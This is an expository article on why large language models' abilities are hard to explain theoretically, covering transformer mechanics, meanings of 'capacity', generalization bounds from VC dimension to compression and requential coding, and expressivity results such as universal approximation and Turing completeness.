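# Why the capabilities of large language models are hard to explain: what theory, experiment and observation show about neural network capacity and architecture

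## What a large language model is, and what explaining one would require

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To produce an answer, the program picks the next word or piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, and some have trillions. Engineers design the chain of operations, but they do not choose the values of the parameters. These start out random, and an automatic procedure called training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model better predicts a huge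 body of text.

The equations for the network and its training fit on a few pages, but nobody can derive from them whether the finished model will translate Welsh, find the bug in a program or multiply two four-digit numbers. To find out, developers train the model and test it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls the theory of these systems "disproportionately nascent" compared with their engineering success.

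### Loss and gradient descent

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Predicting one token at a time lets it assign a probability to any text, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Heintz (2026) gives an example in lecture slides, where "I saw a van" should get a higher probability than the similar-sounding "eyes awe of an".

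Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.001 gives 6.91, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. No model reaches zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

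Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. Calculus yields a slope for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The update moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L the list of slopes, and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of the text, and engineers refine the rule. A model makes trillions of these predictions in training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The rule contains no term for grammar, arithmetic or truth, so any ability a model gains in these came from steps that reduced prediction error.

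### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard one. The token "bank" in "They rowed across the pond and sat on the bank" serves here as an example of the steps in a transformer. The example uses the sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as given in the lecture chapter *Transformers*.

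The program starts by looking up "bank" in a table that has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The row is a list of 12,288 numbers, called the token's embedding. The program then adds numbers that encode the token's position in the text. The resulting list, or vector, would be the same if "bank" in that position meant a savings bank. Only the context determines which meaning applies, and *Transformers (II)* (O'Connor, 2025) uses this example to show why a model needs attention.

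Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of parameters, which yields three shorter vectors. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, defines them by their roles. The query represents the token as the current focus, the key represents a token as something to compare with that focus, and the value is what goes into the output. For "bank", with query *q*, the program compares *q* with the key *k* of each token up to and including "bank" itself and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

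weight of token *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The output is the average of the values under these weights. If training has produced matrices for which the query of "bank" and the key of "pond" have a large product, most of what arrives at "bank" comes from "pond". Each layer does this many times in parallel, with separate matrices.

The feed-forward layer comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (such as one that moves negative numbers towards zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one. About two-thirds of GPT-3's parameters are in these layers.

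Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the vector, an arrangement called a residual connection. After 96 rounds of both, the vector for "bank" is its original embedding plus 192 additions. A final matrix turns this vector into 50,257 scores, and the softmax function (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

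Newer models differ more in their components than in their overall design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that still consists of transformer blocks, but its feed-forward layers are split into "experts", only some of which run for each token. In the first several blocks, a fixed formula determines which experts run, based only on the token's ID number.

### Pretraining and post-training

A large language model is first trained to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then trains it to answer, usually using example answers, pairs of answers with one marked as better, and tasks where a program can check the result and give a reward.

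Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the whole training sequence for a model with 32 billion parameters, including the data and the intermediate versions, which commercial developers rarely do. Pretraining used about 5.5 trillion tokens. The model then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 more. Developers call the stage between pretraining and post-training midtraining, though the term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025).

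The stages matter for any explanation because people use the post-trained model, while much of the theory concerns next-token loss. A result about pretraining carries over only if post-training does not change what the result describes, and showing that requires separate evidence. Releases like Olmo 3 make it possible to collect this evidence. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, three of them stage by stage.

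### Four meanings of "capacity"

People often cite a model's capacity to explain what it can or cannot do. The word "capacity" has four meanings in this literature, and we can seldom infer anything about capacity in one sense from a fact about capacity in another.

Statistical capacity is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of data points for which the class can reproduce every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. A horoscope vague enough to fit any week has high capacity in this sense, so the fact that it fit last week is no evidence about next week.

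A network's expressive capacity is the range of functions or computations it could carry out with some setting of its parameters, whether or not training has produced that setting.

Storage capacity is the amount of information about its training data, measured in bits, that a trained network can hold. It doesn't measure what the network can do, just as the number of photographs that fit on a memory card doesn't measure what a camera can do.

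Effective capacity is the set of functions that the training procedure reaches, which may be a small part of what the architecture could express. Unlike expressive capacity, it depends on the data, the update rule and the length of training, so two models with the same architecture can have different effective capacities.

Even careful writers sometimes shift from one meaning of capacity to another. Gan and colleagues describe the universal approximation theorem of 1989, which established that neural networks can represent any continuous function, and then call ChatGPT "the definitive proof of that potential". But the theorem is about expressive capacity. It guarantees that suitable parameters exist but doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds them, which was the part in doubt. Sceptics make a similar shift when they argue that a model with room to memorize its training text must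 have done so (inferring effective capacity from storage capacity), or that a network flexible enough to fit random data must fail on new data (inferring effective capacity from statistical capacity).

### Separate questions inside "why does it work?"

The question in the heading has at least five parts:

- Can the architecture represent a good solution?
- Why does training find one?
- Why does the solution carry over to new text?
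- Why does lower loss bring particular abilities?
- What computation produces a given answer?

Theorists have long studied the part of this list that concerns error. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) divides a model's error on new data into representation error (the best that the architecture allows), optimization error (how far training falls short of that best) and generalization error (how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data). The division makes the mathematics manageable, but it separates optimization from generalization, which the same gradient steps determine in a real model. Researchers who study generalization often assume that training has found the best solution, and those who study optimization often leave generalization out.

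Each part is also harder than it looks. For representation, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points to the curse of dimensionality. Covering a space at ten points per direction takes 10 points for a line, 100 for a square and 10ⁿ for *n* dimensions, which is infeasible for the high-dimensional inputs that networks handle successfully. Knowing that a large enough network exists therefore explains little, and something about real data must make the problem easier than the worst case. On selection, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take it as apparent that networks are expressive enough, but say it remains unclear how training picks a good function from such a large class.

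A model's abilities need a separate explanation from its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the last digit of a sum, and that a model goes from guessing among ten digits (a loss of 2.30 on those tokens) to certainty (a loss of zero). Its average loss falls by only 0.00023, which a developer would not notice on the loss curve. A theory that predicted the loss to three decimal places could therefore still fail to predict the new ability.

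A correct answer also doesn't show how the model computed it. A network could complete sums by looking them up in a stored table or by adding digits and carrying. Both methods give the same answers for sums in the table, but only carrying works for sums the table lacks. This is why the computation matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model in a new situation.

### Nothing is hidden, and that does not settle it

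Researchers wrote the equations that govern large language models, whereas in most sciences they have to infer the governing equations from observation. Simon and colleagues define a deep learning system by its architecture, data, objective and update rule. All four are explicit, and anyone with access to a training run can record every parameter, internal value and gradient at each step. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Billions of parameters change together, each change depends nonlinearly on the others, and no one has found a simple description of the data that drive the process.

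Quanta Magazine observes that a neuroscientist would be delighted to have equivalent records of a brain, but that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that complexity alone makes neural networks hard to explain. Physicists handle large collections of molecules well, though these are also complex, because they have quantities with a clear meaning, such as mass and spin, and know at which scale to look for the cause of a given behaviour. Researchers often cannot tell whether a neural network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the update rule or the data. Nguyen also raises the possibility that some of a network's computations have no short description that a human could follow.

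The two positions agree about the facts but disagree about whether there are intermediate quantities, coarser than single parameters and finer than whole answers, that make a network's behaviour simple to describe. Simon and colleagues bet that there are. Their best argument is that networks with different architectures and data often develop similar internal patterns, which suggests a common and simpler cause. The bet is reasonable, but they concede that the apparent similarity depends on how one measures it, so recording more of what happens inside networks will not settle the question.

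### Describing, predicting, explaining

A record of last year's tides in a harbour is a description. Sailors also had usable tables predicting the next year's tides before anyone had a theory of gravity. The theory explains the tides by showing what they depend on, so we can use it to work out what they would be if the moon were twice as far away.

The same differences apply to language models. Running an exact copy of a model predicts its answer to a prompt without explaining it. The best-known predictions in the field come from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the loss of models of different sizes. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a law may summarize what happens without giving the mechanism. A fitted curve holds for models trained much like the ones it was fitted to, but an explanation should also let us predict which changes would make the curve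 inaccurate.

Loose terms such as "emergence" make it harder to tell which of the three a given claim offers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds no consensus on the term's definition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that some papers apply it to sudden jumps in test scores as models grow, and others to any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. They would reserve it for cases where a system reorganizes so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for a mass of molecules. Such a description would be a good part of an explanation, but reporting a jump in scores only describes a result and isn't evidence that such a description exists.

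"Reasoning" also lacks a settled definition. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), whether models truly reason depends on whether the word means thinking as humans do or solving the problem. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that the usual definitions, based on logical and systematic thought, do not fit a system that maps each context to probabilities for the next token. That mapping alone does not establish the conclusion, because a program that applied the rules of logic flawlessly could fit the same mathematical description. Højer's proposed measurement is more useful than the argument over the word. It involves rewriting a problem in ways that leave its logic unchanged and recording how much the model's probabilities change.

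Researchers study the five questions with several methods, some of which come closer than others to the models people use. A proof is certain but often concerns a simplified network. Researchers can run behavioural tests on the real product, but these show only what it did.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Prove what follows from stated assumptions | What can the architecture represent, and how large can the error on new data be? |
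| Solvable models of training | Simplify the network or the data until the learning equations have a solution (the programme that Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics) | Why does training arrive at one solution and not another? |
| Controlled experiments | Train networks that differ in one ingredient, or on data made for the purpose | Which ingredient causes which result, and how much can a network store? |
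| Inspection of trained models | Record and alter internal values, looking for features (represented properties of the input) and circuits (groups of parts that compute something together) | What computation produces a given answer? |
| Measurements across model sizes | Fit scaling laws and compare test scores | How does the loss fall with size, and do abilities follow it? |
| Tests of behaviour | Pose new, altered or reworded problems | Where does an ability hold up, and where does it fail? |

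## Theorems about generalization: why counting parameters does not explain success on new data

Theorems in statistical learning theory limit the generalization gap, the extra error that a model makes on new data from the same source as its training data. For large neural networks, the classical theorems, which use the number of parameters, give only vacuous bounds, meaning limits so loose that they rule nothing out. Newer theorems give tighter bounds by using the number of bits it takes to write down the trained model instead.

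### Why a small class of models is safe

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with the example of a shopper who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. A model is any rule that marks some combinations of colour and softness as good. Its training error is the share of tasted mangoes it misclassifies, and its true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new one. The theory assumes that tasted and new mangoes are independent draws from the same source.

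Suppose the shopper writes down one rule before tasting anything. The *m* tasted mangoes then work like an opinion poll, and the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*m*ε²). A shopper who tastes first and then picks the best of *N* rules has a harder problem, because one of the *N* may fit by luck. But the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most *N* times the figure for a single rule. If we set this probability to δ and solve for ε, we get

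gap ≤ √( (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*) )

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all *N* rules at once, and therefore for whichever one the shopper picks. This property, that training error is close to true error for every model in the class simultaneously, is uniform convergence. With 1,000 mangoes, 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 7 percentage points. A million rules raise that only to 9, because the formula contains the logarithm of *N*.

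Infinitely many straight lines cross the square of colours and softnesses, so ln *N* is infinite and cannot be used. We can instead use the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three mangoes that are not in a row in every possible way, but cannot do this for any four. A class with VC dimension *d* can label *m* points in at most roughly *m*^*d* ways, far fewer than the 2^*m* that exist, so *d* ln *m* replaces ln *N*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence for every possible source of data exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

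Even in this classical theory, the number of parameters is only a proxy for VC dimension. The sine curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension, because the wave can oscillate fast enough to pass above or below each of any number of suitably chosen points, in any combination. For neural networks, however, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and at the sizes in use the bounds are too loose to guarantee anything. Networks can still succeed on new data without contradicting the theorem, which only gives conditions that guarantee success, but the theorem does not explain why they succeed.

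### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the classical explanation by training standard image networks on altered copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In some copies, each label had a set probability of being replaced by a class drawn at random. In the most extreme copy, every label was random, so there was no relationship between pictures and labels to learn. They did not change the networks or the training settings.

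A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on its 50,000 training images whether the labels were true or random. On new images, it scored 86% after training on true labels and 10%, the rate expected from guessing, after training on random labels. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

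Each network had the same VC dimension in all its CIFAR-10 runs because its architecture didn't change. Yet Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on the class of models must hold for both runs, so it can't be lower than 90 points.

Gradient descent reached the networks that memorize random labels, so effective capacity is not simply limited to well-behaved networks. Regularization, which uses devices such as penalties on large parameters to keep a model from fitting too closely, does not explain success on new data either, since Inception scored 89% on new images with two such devices and 86% with neither. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes. It depends only on the training algorithm, so it also has the same value for true and random labels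 and cannot explain the difference in accuracy on new images.

These results are about image networks from ten years ago. Olmo 3, a language model, trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, and no model reaches zero loss on that much text. The puzzle of why networks that fit their training data perfectly still do well on new data is therefore less relevant to language models in pretraining. But one finding also applies to them: a bound computed from the architecture alone can't distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorized noise.

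### Double descent, and a limit on uniform convergence

In the textbook account, test error follows a U as models grow, because small models miss patterns and large ones fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues tested increasingly large models of several kinds, including neural networks and decision trees. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, test error followed the U until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fell again, in some cases below the bottom of the U. This pattern is called double descent, and a perfect fit to the training data that does not harm performance on new data is called benign interpolation.

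Test error probably falls a second time because larger models have more ways to fit the training data. A model at the threshold has few ways to fit every point, and they tend to be contorted. A much larger model has many, some of them smooth, and training may favour those. Such a preference has been proved for linear models, where gradient descent from a suitable starting point ends at the perfect fit with the smallest parameters. In 2023, Curth and colleagues argued that for several of the methods other than deep networks, the error curve becomes a U again when plotted against the effective number of parameters instead of the nominal one. If so, double descent is partly a product of how researchers measured model size, which is another reason not to trust the nominal count.

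A perfect fit to noisy labels also limits how small the classical bounds can be. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, so that even the best possible model errs on 10% of new cases. A model that fits its training labels perfectly has no training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new cases is at least 10 percentage points however much data it has seen, and no valid bound on that gap can be smaller.

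Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, made the uniform convergence bound as tight as they could by applying it only to the networks that gradient descent actually produces on typical training sets. They still found examples where the bound is nearly vacuous. In one, a network learns to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre and slightly different sizes, and it does well on new points. If each training point is moved straight across to the other sphere and given that sphere's label, the network gets the moved points wrong, because training has bent its boundary around the original ones. But the moved points are just as probable a sample as the originals, so for a typical sample, some network in the class has a low true error and yet fails on nearly the whole sample. A bound that holds for every network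 in the class must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100% between the error on the sample and the true error.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

The derivation for *N* rules gave each rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but nothing requires equal shares. Suppose we fix a code, before seeing any data, that gives every possible model its own string of bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. A theorem called Kraft's inequality guarantees that 2^(−*C*), summed over all the models, comes to at most one, where *C* is the length of a model's string. We can then allow a model with a *C*-bit string a failure probability of δ·2^(−*C*), and the total stays within δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

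gap ≤ √( (*C* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*) )

with *m* independent examples. Neither the number of parameters nor the VC dimension appears. The class may contain networks that fit any noise whatever, and the bound is still small for a network with a short string. It is the simplest member of a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, in which a weighting of the models, fixed before the data arrive, replaces the size of the class.

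In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to contain them in some form, which takes about 166,000 bits in any code. The formula then gives a bound of 1.07 on the gap, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter string, which would give a much smaller bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's result on spheres is also consistent with the formula. Their networks can't have short strings, because a short string would have guaranteed a small gap on the moved points as well.

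A language model with 1 billion parameters might be trained on 20 billion tokens, the ratio that developers treat as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. If each parameter takes 16 bits, its usual size in memory, *C* is 16 billion and the gap is at most 0.53. If the model predicts the wrong token 60% of the time in training, the theorem limits its error on new text to 113%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. If the same model could be compressed to 1 bit per parameter, the gap would be at most 0.13 and the error at most 73%. More training text also lowers the limit. With Olmo 3's 170 tokens per parameter, the gap would be at most 0.18 even at 16 bits per parameter.

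This calculation treats tokens as independent examples, although "York" is much more likely after "New" than elsewhere. It also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, whereas the loss in pretraining, −ln *p*, has no upper limit.

### From documents to tokens

Lotfi and colleagues dealt with both problems in their 2024 paper *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted whole documents as the examples, which makes independence more plausible. They also mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/*V*, so the loss can't exceed ln(*V*/α). To keep the code short, they confined training to a small random set of directions. But a collection has far fewer documents than tokens, and a smaller *m* loosens the bound. Their later paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points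 for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens instead, using theorems that allow each item in a sequence to depend on everything before it.

Finzi and colleagues sharpened this in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025). Their bound, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Requential Coding*, is

gap ≤ *c* ln *V* + (Σ + √2) √*c*

Here *c* is the code length per training token in nats (natural-logarithm units), plus a negligible term for δ. The number Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The table gives the results for the example above, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It leaves out the Σ term, so the true values in the last column are higher.

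| Bits per parameter | Gap for a loss between 0 and 1 | Gap for the pretraining loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Guessing at random among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. For a model with a training loss of 3 nats and 16 bits per parameter, the best guarantee would be a loss of at most 10.1 nats on new data, hardly better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues got useful bounds by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which changes a model's predictions only a little.

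Their theorem concerns a narrower kind of generalization than the word usually suggests. It compares the training loss with the expected loss when each next token is drawn afresh but the preceding text stays exactly as it was in the training data. A small gap therefore shows that the model has not just memorized which of several possible continuations happened to occur, but it does not guarantee how well the model will predict a document it has never seen.

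Rounding also has a limit, because a code that stores every parameter needs at least one bit for each, even if the network has learned almost nothing from training. The code's length therefore still grows with the number of parameters, a dependence the theory was meant to avoid.

### Coding what the model learned

Qiu and colleagues avoid this by describing how to recreate the network through training. An older method of this kind, prequential coding, transmits the training text itself, compressed with the help of the partly trained network. The receiver recovers the text and repeats the training. This costs nothing per parameter, but it does cost bits for every unpredictable name and date in the text, even if the network learns nothing from them. Requential coding transmits a much cheaper substitute for the text:

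1. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student. They also share the update rule and the starting number of a random-number generator.
2. The student generates a series of candidate batches of text. Since both copies and both generators are the same, the receiver can produce the same candidates in the same order.
3. The sender also has a teacher, a second network that is training on real text and is somewhat ahead of the student. A sampling rule compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the candidates and accepts one of them. The rule ensures that accepted batches are distributed as if the teacher had written them.
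4. The sender transmits only the position of the accepted candidate in the series.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch and go back to step 2.

The receiver ends up with the trained student without needing the teacher or the real text. Each message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is the average of log₂(*Q*/*P*) over text from the teacher, where *Q* and *P* are the probabilities that teacher and student give to it. If the two agree, the first candidate will do and the message is a few bits long. If the divergence is 10 bits, the sender has to search through about 2¹⁰, or 1,000, candidates, and the position of the chosen one takes about 10 bits to write. The total length of the messages is therefore roughly the sum of the divergences between teacher and student over training.

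No one could send a large network this way in practice, because the search grows exponentially with the divergence. But the bound only requires that the code exists, and its length is easy to compute. Qiu and colleagues drew the batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which took about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

For models of 100 million parameters, this code length per token was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of prequential coding, so the bounds are tight. Qiu and colleagues trained networks of 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on 2 billion characters each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that the models read one character at a time. The upper bound on the loss fell from 1.51 nats per character for the smallest network to 1.38 for the largest, while guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56. A loss of 1.38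 corresponds to a typical probability of 25% for the right character. When they instead gave each network 20 characters per parameter, the bound on the generalization gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters. The bounds also improved with size for models of up to a billion parameters that read ordinary tokens instead of characters. These bounds were tighter than those from an idealized version of Finzi and colleagues' method, which assumes that rounding the parameters to 4 bits loses no accuracy.

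The most direct evidence on parameter counting comes from comparing models at equal loss. Larger networks took fewer bits to encode, even though the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this saving may come from the extra computation a larger network uses to decode its own training data. A small model might compress better with the same extra computation.

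They also trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The code kept growing while the training loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass, so the bound correctly indicated overfitting. Their claim that the guaranteed gap would vanish for larger models is weaker, because it extrapolates from a fit to only five model sizes. In that fit, which excluded the smallest models, code length per parameter fell as a power law of model size, and the gap would vanish if this trend continued.

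The guarantee applies to the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher. Nobody has computed a requential code for a commercial model, which would require retraining the model alongside a second network.

### Bounds for small changes to a finished model

Post-training is an easier case because the code has to describe only the change to the pretrained model. That model existed before the new examples, so the sender and the receiver can both already have it, and it adds nothing to the length of the code.

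Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this approach to training where a program checks and rewards the answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the usual way, then trained a second, compressed copy to imitate it by adjusting very few values. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% higher than the original model's measured accuracy and within 6–11% of the compressed copy's score.

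Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did the same for models that classify chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Their bounds depended more on how much the judge had changed than on how large it was. At their most extreme setting, the change to an 8-billion-parameter judge took 80 bits to describe. Even with their smallest dataset, 792 labelled examples, the simple formula above would give a gap of at most 0.19. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, their most compact method guaranteed error rates of no more than 17–23%, depending on the judge. A common fine-tuning method that stores far larger changes gave vacuous bounds in every case, even with that much data.

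Both results require the pretrained model to be independent of the examples. This condition fails if some of the examples were in the pretraining data, which is hard to check without access to that data. Public collections of mathematics problems are an obvious risk.

### Whether "simplicity" explains anything

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues from bounds of this kind that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He shows that a polynomial of degree 150, with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of *x*, draws a sensible curve through orderly data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predates deep learning, reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found with noisy labels. Wilson argues that these models and neural networks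 share a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent almost anything but favor simple solutions among those that fit. He doesn't claim that everything is understood, and he counts the learning of internal representations and the ability to pick up a task from the prompt among the features that set deep networks apart.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simple" has changed its meaning. In the classical theory it describes a class of models, and a theorem connects a simple class with a small gap. The guarantee is the same for a small class of bizarre rules as for a small class of tidy ones. In the newer accounts "simple" describes a single model that is smooth, has small parameters or has a short description. But the length of a description depends on the language, and any given model has a short description in some language. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that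 connects a single model's simplicity with generalization as the classical one does for classes. Without one, they argue, the appeal to Occam's razor is an assumption about the world.

Compression bounds seem to be the missing theorem. The formula with *C* applies to a single model and holds for every source of independent examples, without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, so the connection still depends on an assumption about the data. This is a fair objection to using the bounds to predict success before training. After training, however, the length of the code can be measured, so Qiu and colleagues did not have to assume that their student models were compressible.

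The philosophers are right, though, that the theorem does not depend on simplicity in any ordinary sense. The proof works because at most 2^*C* models can have strings of *C* bits, and fewer models means fewer chances that one fits the data by luck. The theorem would still hold if we assigned the shortest strings to the most complicated networks, as long as we did so before seeing the data. This is the classical argument about small classes of models, extended so that the guarantee weakens as a model's string gets longer.

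The remaining question is why training on text produces networks that have a short description in a code nobody designed for that text. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the learning method alone can't explain this. For any method, there is some source of data on which it will probably end up with a high error, so success on text must depend on a match between the method and the text. A compression bound can show that the match exists but not why. Qiu and colleagues measured how the match varies by training models on 5 billion tokens each of several kinds of data. The models learned very little from random strings or endlessly repeating ones, more from images, and most from text. This measures how much learnable structure text has instead of just assuming it has some, but the models were transformers, and another architecture might give a different result. Wilson is right that existing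 mathematics allows for networks that can fit noise and still generalize, but that doesn't mean it explains why they generalize.

### What lies outside every bound

All of these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues note that their guarantees fail under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, unless labelled examples from the new source are available. A new system prompt or a change to the chatbot being supervised is enough to void the guarantee for the safety judges of Lamb and colleagues. Users of language models constantly cause such shifts by asking things that no one has written down before.

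The pretraining bounds also don't show whether a model has a particular ability, because they limit only its average loss. In the earlier example, learning to get the last digit of sums right lowered the average loss by 0.00023. The tightest gap reported above, 0.26 nats per character, is about a thousand times larger, so a model could gain or lose that entire ability while staying well within the range the bound allows. Zhu and colleagues' bounds are more informative here because they limit the error on a chosen task, but someone has to choose the task and collect the examples first.

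Even if the gap were zero, two models with the same test loss could behave differently, as Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. One of their examples is an artificial language in which every text consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. No text in this language starts with *b*. Given a prompt that does, one model might continue it so that the counts of *a* and *b* are equal, and another might produce a jumble. Such prompts have probability zero in the training source, so they don't affect the loss, and no amount of test data from that source could distinguish the two models. Whether training produces one or the other depends on the architecture and the update rule, and neither appears in a bound on the loss.

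## Theorems about computation: what a transformer can and cannot represent

Expressive capacity concerns whether an architecture could do a given task at all, which generalization bounds don't show. Theorists study it by comparing transformers with the abstract machines of computer science. The results depend mostly on how precise the arithmetic is and how many tokens the model may write before it answers. A transformer can run any program under generous assumptions, but under stricter ones it probably can't keep track of five objects through a long series of swaps.

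### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem, which Gan and colleagues treat as the mathematical assurance behind neural networks, is precise but rather weak. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a network with a single layer of neurons between input and output that stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. For a function of one number, the idea of the proof is that a pair of neurons can produce a bump that is close to zero almost everywhere, and enough bumps of suitable heights, side by side, approximate any continuous curve.

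A network built this way is a lookup table with smoothed edges, so it is subject to the curse of dimensionality. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table may need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. The theorem still holds because the network can be as large as the function requires. It therefore doesn't establish what a network of a given size can do, and it doesn't cover data or training. Polynomials have the same approximation property, as Weierstrass proved in 1885, so the property alone can't explain why language models built from neural networks work so well.

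The theorem also concerns inputs of a fixed size, but a language model has to handle texts of many lengths with the same parameters. A more useful question is which tasks a transformer can do as its input grows.

### Turing completeness

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. It can run any algorithm, and a system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing complete. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing complete, but *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) points out that this early work assumed infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful feed-forward layers. A number with unlimited digits can store a text of any length, which the 16-bit numbers in a real model can't do.

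Later proofs need less precision because the transformer's output takes the place of the Turing machine's tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the method. The transformer writes tokens that record each step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol from that step. A proof from 2026 covers standard softmax attention, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

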